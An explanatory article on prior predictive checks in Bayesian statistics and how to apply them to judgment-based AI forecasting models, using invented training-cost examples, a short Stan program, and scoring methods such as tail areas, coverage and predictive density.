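# Prior predictive checks for judgment-based forecasting models

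## What a prior predictive check is

A prior predictive check is a test that an analyst runs on a probabilistic model before fitting it to data. The analyst draws values for the model's inputs from their probability distributions, runs the model on each draw, and checks whether the simulated results could plausibly occur in the real world. The method comes from Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities and updates it as data arrive. It works just as well on forecasts whose inputs come from expert judgment, including many forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI).

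Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate what the largest AI training run will cost ten years from now (the numbers here are invented). She thinks the largest run today costs between $100 million and $1 billion, and that the cost will multiply by between 1.5 and 4 each year. Few colleagues would dispute either range. She spreads her probability evenly over each range on a logarithmic scale, draws one starting cost and one growth rate per simulation, and compounds the growth over ten years. The median final cost is about $2.5 trillion, and about one simulation in eight exceeds $100 trillion, roughly the world economy's annual output. She doesn't believe such costs are that likely, but the result follows from two ranges that she finds reasonable individually.

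### Definition and procedure

Each of her ranges, with the probability she spreads over it, is a prior, the distribution that a model input has before anyone fits it to data. The cost of the largest run in a given year is an observable, a quantity that the model implies and that people can record. The model usually also needs an observation model, which turns an underlying quantity into a recorded figure. Outsiders rarely see what a training run really cost, so they publish estimates. These contain errors and cover only the runs that somebody heard about, and an observation model has to account for both problems.

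Write θ for the inputs and y for the observables. The prior predictive distribution is then

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

where p(θ) is the prior and p(y | θ) is the probability of the record y when the inputs have the values θ, observation model included. The integral averages over every possible setting of the inputs and weights each setting by its prior probability. Almost nobody solves it by hand. Simulation does the same job:

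1. Draw one set of inputs θ from the prior.
2. Run the model on that set and simulate a record y, noise and all.
3. Repeat a few hundred or a few thousand times.
4. Compare the pile of simulated records with what people know about the real quantity.

ArviZ's *Prior and Posterior predictive checks*, a guide to a software library for examining Bayesian models, applies these steps to human height. Its first model gives the average height a prior centred on 0 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and gives the spread between people a similarly careless prior. The model is symmetric around zero, so half of the simulated people have negative height, and most of the rest are shorter than a newborn baby. Moving the centre of the prior to 175 cm fixes most of this. Some simulated people are still taller than 200 cm or shorter than 150 cm, as some real people are.

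The fourth step requires choosing what to look at, because a whole simulated data set is too much to judge by eye. Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth (2019), in *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science*, reduce each data set to a summary statistic and set thresholds for it. In a reading experiment, they would regard a reading time under 50 milliseconds or over 2,000 as extreme. A few extreme values in the simulations are fine, but a large number means that the priors or the model need work. Schad and colleagues also point out that a critic can turn an objection into a summary statistic and show where the model goes wrong. This seems a better way to argue about a forecast than exchanging intuitions about its inputs.

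ArviZ's guide says that step four should use general knowledge of the subject, not the observed data, because an analyst who tunes the priors to the data and then fits the model to the same data has counted the evidence twice. A forecaster who doesn't plan to fit the model can compare the simulations with history more freely, though adjusting the priors until the simulations match the record is arguably a form of fitting.

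### From imagined telepathy to simulated data

Schad and colleagues trace the idea to what Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, called the device of imaginary results. Good wanted a way to estimate probabilities that are hard to judge, such as the initial probability that a certain man is telepathic. If the man were guessing random digits, each correct guess would multiply the odds on telepathy by ten, because a telepath would always be right and a lucky guesser has one chance in ten each time. Twenty correct digits in a row would multiply the odds by 10²⁰. Anyone who would then think telepathy more likely than not must have started with a probability above 10⁻²⁰, and anyone who would still be doubtful after three correct digits must have started below 10⁻³. These limits are very loose, but they bound a probability that nobody could have stated directly.

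Good reasons backwards, from imagined data to the prior, and he simulates nothing. The forward direction belongs to the statistician George Box. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, splits a model into two factors:

p(y, θ) = p(θ | y) p(y)

The factor p(θ | y) is the posterior, the distribution of the inputs given the data, and is used for estimation. The factor p(y) is the prior predictive distribution, which is used to criticize the model. A companion report, *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980), puts criticism first because estimates from a model are of doubtful relevance, however carefully computed, if the actual data look very improbable under p(y). Box (1982) later argued that Bayesian updating cannot replace criticism. Updating is conditional on the model, so it can shift belief among the possibilities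 the model contains but cannot reveal that all of them are bad.

In an example of such a comparison from Bailey and Box, the prior puts the mean of some quantity at 2, with a variance of 5, and ten measurements then average 4.20. Under this prior, sample averages have a predicted standard deviation of about 2.2. The observed average is more than double the expected value but only about one standard deviation above it, so Bailey and Box see no evidence against the prior.

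A wide prior passes this sort of comparison easily, but it isn't always a safe choice. In *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017, in print 2019) put vague priors on a model of air pollution, and the simulations returned pollution levels that cannot occur. The title of a paper by Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) gives the general reason, *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (the likelihood is p(y | θ) read as a function of θ). Whether a range for an input is wide or narrow depends on what the rest of the model does with it.

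Computers also made the check practical for more models. Bailey and Box derived p(y) by algebra, which is feasible for a normal distribution but not for most models with a dozen interacting inputs. Simulation requires only that the model can be run. By 2020, when Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues published *Bayesian workflow*, a long guide to building and testing models, the prior predictive check was an ordinary early stage of the work.

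### Harmless priors that add up

That guide includes a demonstration directly relevant to forecasting models with many inputs. It uses logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Each data point has binary predictors, such as whether a person smokes or is over forty. Each predictor has a coefficient, and the sum of the coefficients that apply to a data point determines the odds of a "yes". Gelman and colleagues gave every coefficient an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then simulated 1,000 data sets of 100 points each, with 2, 4 or 15 predictors, and recorded the share of "yes" outcomes in each data set.

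With 2 predictors, the shares spread widely between 0 and 1, so almost any result is plausible under the model. With 15, they cluster near 0 and 1, even though the modeller only added predictors, each with the same modest prior as before, and never stated a belief that extreme shares were likely.

When independent quantities are added, their variances add too, so if *k* coefficients, each with a prior standard deviation of 1, apply to a data point, its log-odds have a standard deviation of √*k*. With 2 coefficients that is 1.4, and a draw one standard deviation above zero gives an 80% chance of "yes". With 15 it is 3.9, and a draw one standard deviation above zero gives a 98% chance. All 100 data points share one set of coefficients, so their probabilities tend to be extreme in the same draws. To give the log-odds the same spread with 15 coefficients as with 2, the modeller would have to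 reduce each prior's standard deviation from 1 to about 0.37.

The training-cost forecaster had the same problem, with years in place of predictors. Her log-cost is the sum of ten annual steps, and each simulation uses one growth rate for all ten, so the errors in the steps all go in the same direction. The problem is therefore worse than in the regression, where independent coefficients partly cancel.

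One remedy in *Bayesian workflow* is to state a prior for the outcome and work out which joint prior on the inputs would produce it. Our forecaster might decide that the largest run in ten years will cost between $10 billion and $1 trillion, then work out which combinations of starting cost and growth rate are compatible with that range. Experts often find this easier, and Gelman and colleagues note that people judge measurable quantities better than they judge unobservable parameters.

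### What the check is not

Its closest relative is the posterior predictive check, which has the same form with one term changed:

p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

Here ỹ is a new simulated record, and the posterior p(θ | y) has replaced the prior. The analyst fits the model first, then checks whether it can reproduce the data. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2011) describes a model of American voting that assumed income had the same effect on the vote in every state. The fitted curves missed the survey averages, so the researchers let the effect vary by state and learned that the voting gap between rich and poor is much wider in Mississippi than in Connecticut.

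*Prior predictive checks*, a chapter in the manual for the Bayesian modelling language Stan, treats the prior check as the limiting case of a posterior check with no data. Without data, the computer can draw the inputs directly with a random number generator and skip the slower algorithms that fitting requires. The histories of the two checks also overlap. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* lists Box's 1980 article among the origins of the posterior check, although the distribution Box used to criticise models averages over the prior.

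With enough data, absurd priors may have little effect on the fitted model, so the model can still pass a posterior check. But if a model is never fitted to data, nothing corrects its priors, and its forecast is whatever they imply.

A sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when the inputs change. In the training-cost example, moving the starting cost across its whole range changes the result tenfold, while moving the growth rate across its range changes it about 18,000-fold. This helps a forecaster with limited time decide which input to research. It doesn't show whether the results are possible, because dividing every simulated cost by a million would leave the sensitivities unchanged. Moving one input at a time can also hide problems that appear only when all the inputs are drawn together. In the logistic regression, raising a single coefficient from zero by one standard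 deviation moves the chance of "yes" from 50% to 73%, which doesn't look like a problem.

Scoring a published forecast means comparing the forecaster's probabilities with the outcome once it is known. This is the fairest test of a forecast but often the slowest, since a distribution over dates that extends to 2060 may take decades to resolve. Scoring also tests only the published answer, so two wrong inputs can cancel out and produce a respectable score. A prior predictive check on intermediate quantities, such as spending, might catch both errors. It can also begin the day the model is published, because data already exist for the years before publication.

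### Forecasts that nobody fits

Many AI forecasts are Monte Carlo forecasts, meaning that they are calculated by repeated random draws. Forecasters write down a distribution for each input, use a computer to draw from these distributions thousands of times, and report the spread of the answers. These distributions are priors, even though no fitting takes place and the forecasters may never use the word "prior". The formula for p(y) requires only a probability distribution over the inputs, regardless of where it came from or whether it will be updated.

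Such a forecaster has already produced most of what a check needs. The headline result, say a distribution over the year in which some kind of AI arrives, is one summary of the simulations, and nobody can compare it with a record because the event lies in the future. But the same simulations usually also contain observables for earlier years, such as how much computing power developers used in 2024 or what they paid for it.

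A Monte Carlo forecast tends to lack an observation model, so whoever runs the check has to supply one. Gelman and colleagues show why the choice matters with the example of an experimenter who counts successes in a series of trials. She may fix the number of trials in advance or continue until she reaches a set number of successes. The two designs are equivalent for estimating the success rate from the results, but not for simulating new results, because one holds the number of trials constant and the other lets it vary. A forecast may also take some inputs, such as economic growth, as given, without assigning them a distribution. The check then has to do the same or extend the model.

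A judgment-based distribution can be tested even though it expresses its author's beliefs. Gelman and Shalizi argue that the prior is part of the model, so whatever the model implies about data counts for or against the prior too. They report meeting Bayesian statisticians who saw their own models as beliefs not open to testing and had no interest in whether they fit the data. Even a strict subjectivist has reason to check a prior, because in Good's theory probabilities are personal but a set of them is unreasonable if it leads to a contradiction. A forecaster who gives a one-in-eight chance to a training run that costs more than the world produces, and who also considers such a run impossible, contradicts herself, and she can discover this without any data.

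Three quantities recur in the AI forecasts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. For example, if new methods get the same result from a tenth of the operations, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶. Time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Training compute is the easiest to compare with a record, because effective compute depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress and time horizon depends on which tasks the testers chose.

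Forecasting models that use these quantities include Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020), which estimates how much training compute a transformative AI system would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when a developer could afford that much. Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model (2023) adds a feedback loop in which AI systems that automate part of the economy also speed up the research and investment behind their successors. The timelines model that accompanied the AI 2027 scenario (2025) extrapolates time horizons to an AI system that can do the work of the best human programmers. All three depend heavily on distributions set by judgment, and some of the years each one simulates have passed since it was published.

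## Simulating observable quantities from a forecasting model

Most forecasting models run only forward from the present, compounding a few growth rates until they reach some milestone. To check such a model, an analyst has to make it produce figures for past years in the same form as the recorded data. That takes half a dozen decisions, and a careless one can hide a fault in the model or suggest one that isn't there.

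### Inputs and observables

Epidemiologists have the same task, because their standard model of an outbreak also runs only forward. *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (Grinsztajn, Semenova and colleagues, 2020) applies this model to influenza at a British boarding school with 763 pupils. In the model, pupils move from susceptible to infected to recovered, at speeds that depend on a transmission rate β and a recovery rate γ. For any pair of rates, the equations return one curve, the number of infected pupils on each day. To generate data from the model, Grinsztajn and colleagues put priors on both rates and on how widely the daily count of pupils in bed scatters around the curve.

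They then checked the simulations in stages, starting with observables that are simple functions of the inputs. The average recovery time is 1/γ, which they expected to be between half a day and 30 days. The number of people one case infects early in an outbreak is β/γ, which they expected to be roughly between 1 and 10. Next they looked at 1,000 simulated curves. In some, nearly the whole school spent two weeks in bed, while in others the outbreak died out. They simulated the daily counts last. Checking each stage helps to locate a fault. If the counts are absurd but the recovery times are sensible, the prior on the recovery rate is probably not the cause.

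An analyst checking an AI forecast would start by listing every number that goes into the model, including those the model's author never thought of as uncertain. A constant in the code, such as a cap on spending, is a prior with all its probability on one value.

Observables need more thought, because errors in two inputs can cancel. *Trends in AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that training costs grow 3.5x a year, the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys grows 1.49x, and the training compute of leading language models grows 5x. The first two rates multiply to 5.2x, which is close to the third, as one would expect if compute is spending times performance per dollar. (The rates cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck.) A forecasting model in which costs grow 2x a year and performance per dollar grows 2.5x also gives 5x for compute, so it would pass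 a check on compute alone even though both inputs are wrong. Adding spending as an observable would expose the problem.

The forecaster must also use the same definition of cost in the model and in the historical record. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run has grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with the price of the chips spread over their working life. That figure excludes research staff, who account for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. If a forecaster simulates the whole cost of development and compares it with the cost of the final run, her simulated costs could look too high by a factor of two or more even if nothing is wrong with her model.

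### Hindcasts and backcasts

A forward-only model can produce past figures in two ways. A hindcast starts the model at an earlier date, say 2016, and runs it forward to the present. A backcast keeps the model's present starting point and runs the equations in reverse.

Forecasters often fix the starting value at today's figure, with no uncertainty, because the forecast begins today. For a hindcast, the analyst has to replace it with a figure from the earlier year and give that figure a distribution as wide as the error in the old record. Otherwise the simulations agree with today's record by construction, and the agreement is uninformative. It's also worth trying several starting years, because a start just before a boom can produce a very different result from a start just after one.

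Hindsight is harder to remove. A forecaster who wrote her priors in 2026 already knew what had happened since 2016, so a hindcast can't show whether she would have predicted it, only whether her equations and priors are compatible with it. She may also object, sometimes fairly, that she meant her growth rate to apply only to the future. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 and, by Epoch AI's figures, has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Someone who now forecasts 2.5x a year would fail a hindcast of 2023 but might still be right about next year. The objection is much weaker if the model applies one rate to all years or if its author uses the past to defend the rate.

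A backcast avoids the search for an old starting value, and for steady exponential growth it only requires dividing by the growth factor once for each year. It is a quick way to see what history a model implies, and a later section describes one for the AI 2027 timelines model. All its paths pass through the present, so only earlier years can reveal a mismatch with the historical record. Some equations also don't reverse well. If a model caps spending and spending is at the cap today, either fast or slow growth could have led there, so the equations don't determine the past. The school epidemic has a similar problem. Nearly every outbreak ends with a handful of pupils in bed, and estimates of the peak based on the last day's count would be wildly different for counts of one and three.

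### The measurement process

An experiment on risk-taking shows the danger of skipping the observation model. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a participant pumps up a balloon to increase a reward and can cash out at any point before the balloon bursts, which ends the trial. *The experiment is just as important as the likelihood* (Kennedy, Simpson and Gelman, 2019) reports a prior predictive check on a published model of how people decide when to stop. The simulated participants averaged up to 200 pumps, while the real participant in the data never went beyond about 10, so the priors looked badly wrong.

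But the simulation had left out bursts. The balloons in the data burst with a probability of 10%, 15% or 20% at each pump. Even at 10%, a balloon survives 50 pumps only about once in 200 attempts, so hardly anyone gets that far, however reckless they are. When the simulation included bursts, the same priors gave reasonable numbers of pumps. Leaving them out had also made the number of pumps vary remarkably little from trial to trial in a version of the model that compares sober and drunk participants.

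Kennedy and colleagues admit that they made this mistake themselves the first time. It's easy to make because the published specification omits the chance of a burst, which, like the stopping rule in a series of trials, matters for simulating data but not for fitting the model.

Once the simulation was corrected to include bursts, widening the priors changed little except the length of the tail, because the bursts stopped nearly every extreme participant early. Passing the check is therefore very weak evidence that the model correctly predicts how often people would pump a balloon that never burst. This is tolerable for an experiment in which balloons always burst, but forecasts often extend to conditions that the record doesn't cover. If a cap on chip supply limited every simulated training run in past years, the model would pass with almost any growth rate, but that rate would determine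 its forecasts once the cap was gone.

For training compute, the database supplies much of what an observation model needs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods, sorts the records into three confidence classes, with 90% intervals that extend 3x, 10x or 31x in either direction. GPT-4 is in the widest class because its compute estimate is based on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. The simplest observation model takes the base-10 logarithm of the simulated compute and adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.29, 0.61 or 0.91, depending on the class. This may overstate the error somewhat, because the class reflects whichever of a model's compute, size and data is least certain.

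Some of these errors are probably shared across records. When a developer reports only which chips it used and for how long, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' peak speed by the training time and by an assumed utilisation, typically 30% to 50% in large runs. If the assumed utilisation is generally too low, many of the compute estimates will be too low as well, and averaging them won't remove the error.

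Errors matter more when the observable is a maximum. Suppose five models used the same compute and each record has an independent error from the 3x class. The largest of the five records will typically be about twice the true figure, because taking the maximum selects the largest upward error. Missing records have the opposite effect, since a secret run larger than all the others would make the recorded maximum too low. The database holds only models that developers announced publicly, and Epoch AI warns that, well below the frontier, the true number of published models could easily be four times what it projects from them. An observation model for "the largest training run" should include both effects, though nobody knows the size of the second.

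Some records are themselves model outputs. When an AI model has few published details, Epoch AI sometimes infers its training compute from benchmark scores. These estimates can't test a forecast of how scores depend on compute, because they are calculated by assuming a relationship between the two. Epoch AI advises excluding them from that kind of analysis and labels them so that users can filter them out.

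An observation model can also produce values above a limit built into the forecast. The simulated school epidemic never infects more than the school's 763 pupils, but Grinsztajn and colleagues modelled the daily counts of pupils in bed with a negative binomial distribution, which has no upper bound, and some simulated counts exceeded 763. They judged this harmless in their case. A forecaster should keep the simulated true and recorded figures in separate columns to tell whether an impossible value came from the forecast or from the observation noise.

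### Inputs that move together

Drawing several inputs independently is easiest, but it's often wrong because the inputs are related. For example, a model might include the growth rates of training costs and chip performance per dollar. Better chips might persuade developers to spend more, or let them reach their goals for less. Either way, knowing one rate should change what a forecaster expects the other to be.

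For two inputs on a logarithmic scale, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the analyst can draw two independent standard normal numbers z₁ and z₂ and set

x₁ = μ₁ + σ₁z₁

x₂ = μ₂ + σ₂(ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂)

where ρ is the correlation. Each input keeps its own prior exactly, whatever the value of ρ. That is why nobody can find a wrong correlation by inspecting the inputs one at a time.

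The assumed correlation between growth rates, ρ, has a large effect on the simulated range for training compute. Suppose annual growth in cost has a log standard deviation of 0.42 and annual growth in performance per dollar has a log standard deviation of 0.3, which gives a 90% range of about 0.9x to 2.5x around a median of 1.5x. Training compute grows by the product of the two. If both rates hold for ten years, the top of the 90% range for compute is roughly 5,000 times the median when the rates are independent, 57,000 times when ρ is 0.7, and 140 times when ρ is −0.7. A forecaster can rarely defend a particular value of ρ, but she can run the check at several values and see whether her conclusion changes.

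The simulation should also preserve arithmetic relationships between quantities. If compute equals spending times performance per dollar, the analyst should draw two of the three growth rates and calculate the third. Separate priors on all three would produce simulations in which the amount of compute doesn't match what the spending could buy.

### One growth rate or ten

An input can also be correlated with itself from one year to the next, and in a model that compounds growth, this can matter more than anything else. A simpler version of the training-cost example, again with invented numbers, illustrates this. The largest training run costs exactly $5 million in year 0. Annual cost growth has a lognormal prior (its logarithm is normal) with a median of 3x and a 90% interval from 1.5x to 6x, so the log standard deviation is ln(6/1.5) / (2 × 1.645), or 0.42.

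In a persistent draw, each simulation draws one growth rate and keeps it for all ten years. The cost in year 10 is $5 million times the tenth power of the rate, so the median is about $295 billion and the 90% range runs from about $290 million to $300 trillion. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* puts the world economy at $118 trillion in 2025, and the year-10 cost exceeds that in about 8% of the simulations. If the economy grows for another ten years at its pace since 2021, the share falls only to about 6%.

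If the model instead makes a new draw from the same prior each year, the median stays the same, but the 90% range narrows to between $33 billion and $2.6 trillion. Only about one simulation in 300,000 then produces a cost greater than the output of the world economy.

When growth is drawn separately each year, the errors partly cancel, as the independent coefficients did in the logistic regression. The log of total growth then has a standard deviation of √10 times 0.42, or 1.3. When a single draw applies to all ten years, the standard deviation is ten times 0.42, or 4.2. The cost has to grow by an average of about 5.5x a year to exceed the world economy. That rate is inside the forecaster's 90% interval, so a single persistent draw reaches it fairly often, while separate yearly draws reach it only if growth is exceptionally high in nearly every year.

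Real growth rates usually combine a long-run trend with year-to-year variation, and the forecaster is uncertain about both. If she has the trend wrong, she has it wrong every year. The chip figures have both features, with growth dropping from 6x to 2.5x and then roughly holding at that rate. A simulation can represent this by drawing an average growth rate once and adding a new deviation each year. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks* describes a related scheme called mixed replication, which keeps the top-level quantities fixed and redraws the effects below them.

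If a share ρ of the variance is persistent, then the variance of log growth over T years is

σ²T[1 + (T − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 1 this gives the persistent draw and with ρ = 0 the yearly one. The results for the invented example, all with the same median of $295 billion, are:

| Share of variance that persists | 90% range in year 10 | Simulations above $118 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| All (one draw for ten years) | $290 million to $300 trillion | 8% |
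| Half | $1.7 billion to $50 trillion | 3% |
| One fifth | $7.5 billion to $12 trillion | 0.4% |
| None (new draw each year) | $33 billion to $2.6 trillion | 0.0003% |

Even a modest persistent share widens the range a lot, because its contribution to the variance grows with the square of the number of years. Growth could also follow a pattern the table doesn't cover. If very fast spending one year exhausts budgets and makes the next year slow, the errors cancel more than independent draws would, and the range is narrower than in the last row.

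The forecaster may never have decided which row matches her forecast. "Between 1.5x and 6x a year" could describe any single year or the average over the decade. The second reading requires a persistent draw, and 1.5x to 6x is then a very wide interval. Epoch AI's 95% interval for average cost growth since 2016 is 2.0x to 3.1x. Drawing one growth rate from that interval for the whole decade, starting from the same $5 million, gives a 90% range in year 10 of about $5 billion to $200 billion, and almost no simulated cost exceeds the size of the world economy. Persistence is dangerous mainly when combined with an interval meant for single years. Anyone who elicits such a range from an expert should ask which reading the expert has in mind.

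Yearly draws have the opposite danger, because they can make a forecast look precise when its author has no idea what the trend is. They remove the impossible tail, but the remaining simulations may still not be sensible. If the limit is 1% of world output instead of all of it, 37% of the simulations with persistent draws exceed it, as do 15% of those with yearly draws. The next section explains how to score results like these.

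Treating the starting cost as exactly known is also unrealistic. With the start fixed at $5 million, the 90% range in year 1 is $7.5 million to $30 million. If the starting figure could be off by 3x either way, the range widens to $4 million to $55 million. By year 10, this added uncertainty barely changes the persistent-draw range, because uncertainty about growth is much larger. A fixed start is therefore most misleading in the first few years of a hindcast, when the simulated range is narrow and a small error in the old record can look like a failure of the model.

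### The simulation in code

A Stan program consists of blocks, and the one called generated quantities holds calculations that play no part in fitting. An analyst can put a whole prior predictive simulation there:

```stan
data {
  int<lower=1> T;  // number of years, here 10
}
generated quantities {
  // persistent draw: one growth rate for all years
  real g = lognormal_rng(log(3), 0.42);
  real cost_persistent = 5e6 * g^T;

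  // yearly draws: a new growth rate each year
  real cost_yearly = 5e6;
  for (t in 1:T) {
    cost_yearly *= lognormal_rng(log(3), 0.42);
  }

  // observation model: recorded cost within about 3x of the truth
  real recorded = cost_persistent * lognormal_rng(0, 0.67);
}
```

The analyst runs the model with Stan's fixed-parameter sampler, and each iteration is an independent simulation. For the mixed case, she would draw the average log growth once per simulation from a normal distribution with mean log(3) and standard deviation 0.30. She would then draw each year's log growth around that average with the same standard deviation, so that the average and the yearly variation each contribute half the variance.

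In Python, the equivalent PyMC function is `pymc.sample_prior_predictive`, which makes 500 draws by default. *Part 1*, a NumPyro tutorial from Basis Research, uses `numpyro.infer.Predictive` with the model and a number of samples. A forecaster whose model is already a script may not need any of these tools, since she only has to save the intermediate years as well as the final answer.

Running the author's own code is usually safer than rewriting the model for the check. The statistics blog Khakieconomics points out that people who keep separate programs for simulating and fitting have to make every change twice. It recommends a single program with a switch that turns off the data, so that the output comes from the prior. A separate copy of a forecasting model has the same weakness, and an error in the copy could easily be mistaken for an error in the original.

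The number of draws limits what the check can detect. With 500 draws, the estimate of 8% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a problem. An outcome in the one-in-300,000 tail would almost certainly not appear. Zero cases in 500 draws rule out only probabilities above about 0.6% at 95% confidence. Checking for rarer outcomes requires many more draws or, if the model is simple enough, the formula.

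## Comparing the simulations with the historical record

An analyst can compare simulations with known limits and with recorded data. For example, no test score can exceed 100%, and no developer can spend more on a training run than the world's economic output. Recorded data includes series such as Epoch AI's estimates of what past training runs cost. The limits also apply to future years, so checking against them can reveal impossible predictions from a model that reproduces every recorded year.

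The invented training-cost prior draws a single growth rate, roughly 1.5x to 6x a year, and applies it to the whole decade. Its median of 3x is close to the recorded growth of about 2.5x a year, but 8% of its simulations end with training costs above the output of the world economy.

### Counting impossible results

With S simulations y₁ to y_S and a limit L, the check is a count:

share beyond the limit = (number of simulations with y_s > L) / S

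Checking what share of simulations exceed a limit requires no historical data, and it should use the simulated true values, not the recorded ones. The tolerable share depends on the limit. A score above 100% is impossible by definition, so even one among the true values reveals an error in the equations. World output is a softer limit because the economy grows, and a lognormal prior always leaves some probability beyond any finite value. It is harmless if one simulation in 300,000 exceeds world output, but if eight in a hundred do, the model is making a bad prediction.

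The count excludes everything on the permitted side of the limit, so a prior under which training costs never grow would get a perfect result.

### Plotting simulated paths

For a recorded series, the obvious first step is to plot 50 or 100 simulated paths and the historical record on one chart, with a logarithmic axis if the quantity grows exponentially. This can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. For example, if each simulation uses a single growth rate, every simulated cost path is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If real costs grew 6x a year and then slowed to 2.5x a year, the record would have a bend that no simulated path has, even if it stayed in the middle of the simulated paths throughout.

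A shaded band showing the 90% range in each year would hide this, because it doesn't show how one year's value relates to the next. But an outcome with a 1% chance will be missing from a chart of 100 individual paths more than a third of the time, and people are poor at judging by eye whether a record is unusual or merely off-centre.

### Tail areas

The tail area puts a number on this. For a single observable, it is the share of simulations at least as far out as the record:

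tail area = P(y_sim ≤ y_obs)

with the inequality reversed if the record lies above the median. Box's version works for data of any dimension, because it ranks data sets by their prior predictive density:

P( p(y_sim) ≤ p(y_obs) )

For a bell-shaped distribution this counts both tails, so it is twice the one-sided figure.

In the training-cost example, the logarithm of 2.5 is 0.43 standard deviations below the logarithm of 3. The one-sided tail area is 0.33, which is too large to indicate a conflict.

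Suppose the forecaster widens her interval to between 0.5x and 18x a year, with the same median. She now takes seriously the possibility that costs halve every year for a decade, and also that they multiply by 18 a year. Her tail area improves from 0.33 to 0.43, but the share of simulations above world output rises from 8% to 29%.

Widening any prior centred away from the record makes the check easier to pass. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, show that for a normal model the two-sided tail area approaches 1 as the prior's standard deviation grows without limit. They find this reasonable, since a prior that treats all values as equally likely can't conflict with any of them, and in their setting the data will eventually outweigh the prior. But if nobody fits the forecasting model to data, the prior is never outweighed, and a forecaster who knows nothing could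 pass every tail-area check by using a wide enough prior.

There's also a dispute about whether prior predictive comparisons test anything. In *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference*, a blog exchange with Andrew Gelman, reader Richard Artner imagines drawing one die from a bag of three and rolling it repeatedly. The dice have a 1 on one, two and three faces respectively. Artner's model gives each die a one-in-three chance of being drawn, which is as good as a model could be, but its prior predictive distribution averages over all three dice and doesn't match the behaviour of any of them. He concludes that a mismatch with the true process needn't be a fault in the model.

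Gelman replies that the simulations are predictions of data that might turn up if the model were true. In the dice example, that means a new die as well as new rolls. The check is whether history would be unremarkable among the simulations, which the tail area measures. The simulations as a group needn't look like history, and wide disagreement among them may just reflect real uncertainty. But if they vary widely enough, almost any history would be unremarkable among them.

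### Coverage over several observables

A model usually implies more than one observable. With J of them, an analyst can compute a 90% interval for each and count how many contain the record:

coverage = (number of j with l_j ≤ y_j ≤ u_j) / J

where l_j and u_j are the ends of the interval for observable j. If the model is right, coverage should average about 90%. With ten independent observables, seven or fewer hits would happen about 7% of the time, so seven hits would be a mild warning.

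Forecasting models rarely supply ten independent observables. In the training-cost example, with the starting cost known exactly and recorded growth steady at 2.5x, the record sits at the 33rd percentile of the simulations in all ten years, so the intervals must contain all ten values or none. Ten hits out of ten therefore provide no more support than one. It's better to choose observables that depend on different inputs, such as spending and chip performance per dollar. It's also better to find the expected spread of the coverage by simulation, treating each simulated history in turn as the record and computing its coverage.

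Coverage also doesn't measure how far a miss lies outside its interval, and wide intervals score hits easily. Using the percentile of each record among the simulations, instead of a yes or no, recovers some of the lost information. Schad and colleagues test fitting software in a similar way, by ranking known parameter values among the software's draws and plotting a histogram of the ranks. The histogram should be flat. A U shape means that the distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means that they are too wide, and a lopsided histogram indicates bias. The same shapes would reveal these problems in a forecasting model if there were enough observables to fill a histogram.

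### The log predictive density

To penalise vagueness, the analyst can evaluate the prior predictive density at the record itself:

log p(y_obs) ≈ log [ (1/S) Σ p(y_obs | θ_s) ]

where θ₁ to θ_S are the draws from the prior and p(y_obs | θ_s) comes from the observation model. A prior has only one unit of probability to distribute. Whatever it gives to growth of 0.5x and 18x isn't available near 2.5x.

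If we treat recorded growth as exact, its density (per unit of log growth) is 0.86 under the original training-cost prior and 0.36 under the widened one. Gelman notes in the same exchange that the Bayes factor, a standard measure for comparing two models, is mathematically an integration over the prior predictive distribution. Here it is the ratio of the two densities, about 2.4 to 1, which is only weak evidence for the original prior, whereas the tail area favoured the widened one.

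The table adds the version of the prior that draws a new growth rate each year. Each row compares average growth over ten years with the historical value of 2.5x. The 90% interval contains that value in all three rows, so coverage can't distinguish between them.

| Prior for annual growth | One-sided tail area | Predictive density at the record | Simulations above world output |
|---|---|---|---|
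| 1.5x to 6x, one draw for ten years | 0.33 | 0.86 | 8% |
| 0.5x to 18x, one draw for ten years | 0.43 | 0.36 | 29% |
| 1.5x to 6x, new draw each year | 0.09 | 1.17 | 0.0003% |

Yearly draws have the worst tail area but the best density. The record lies further from the center relative to the spread, but the spread is so much narrower that more probability still falls near the record. Reporting only one of these columns could therefore change which prior looks best.

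No particular value of the density marks a model as acceptable. The value changes with the units, so it's only useful for comparing models on the same data, and a terrible model can still score higher than a worse one. The density is also hard to estimate with many observables, because few draws come near the whole record and those few dominate the average. It doesn't measure how plausible the predictions are for years after the record ends, so a prior could score well and still predict impossible costs.

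### Is it the prior or the equations?

All these scores test the priors and the rest of the model together. Evans and Moshonov distinguish two failures. If the data are surprising under every setting of the inputs, the equations or the observation model is wrong. If some settings fit the data well but the prior gives them little probability, they call the failure prior-data conflict.

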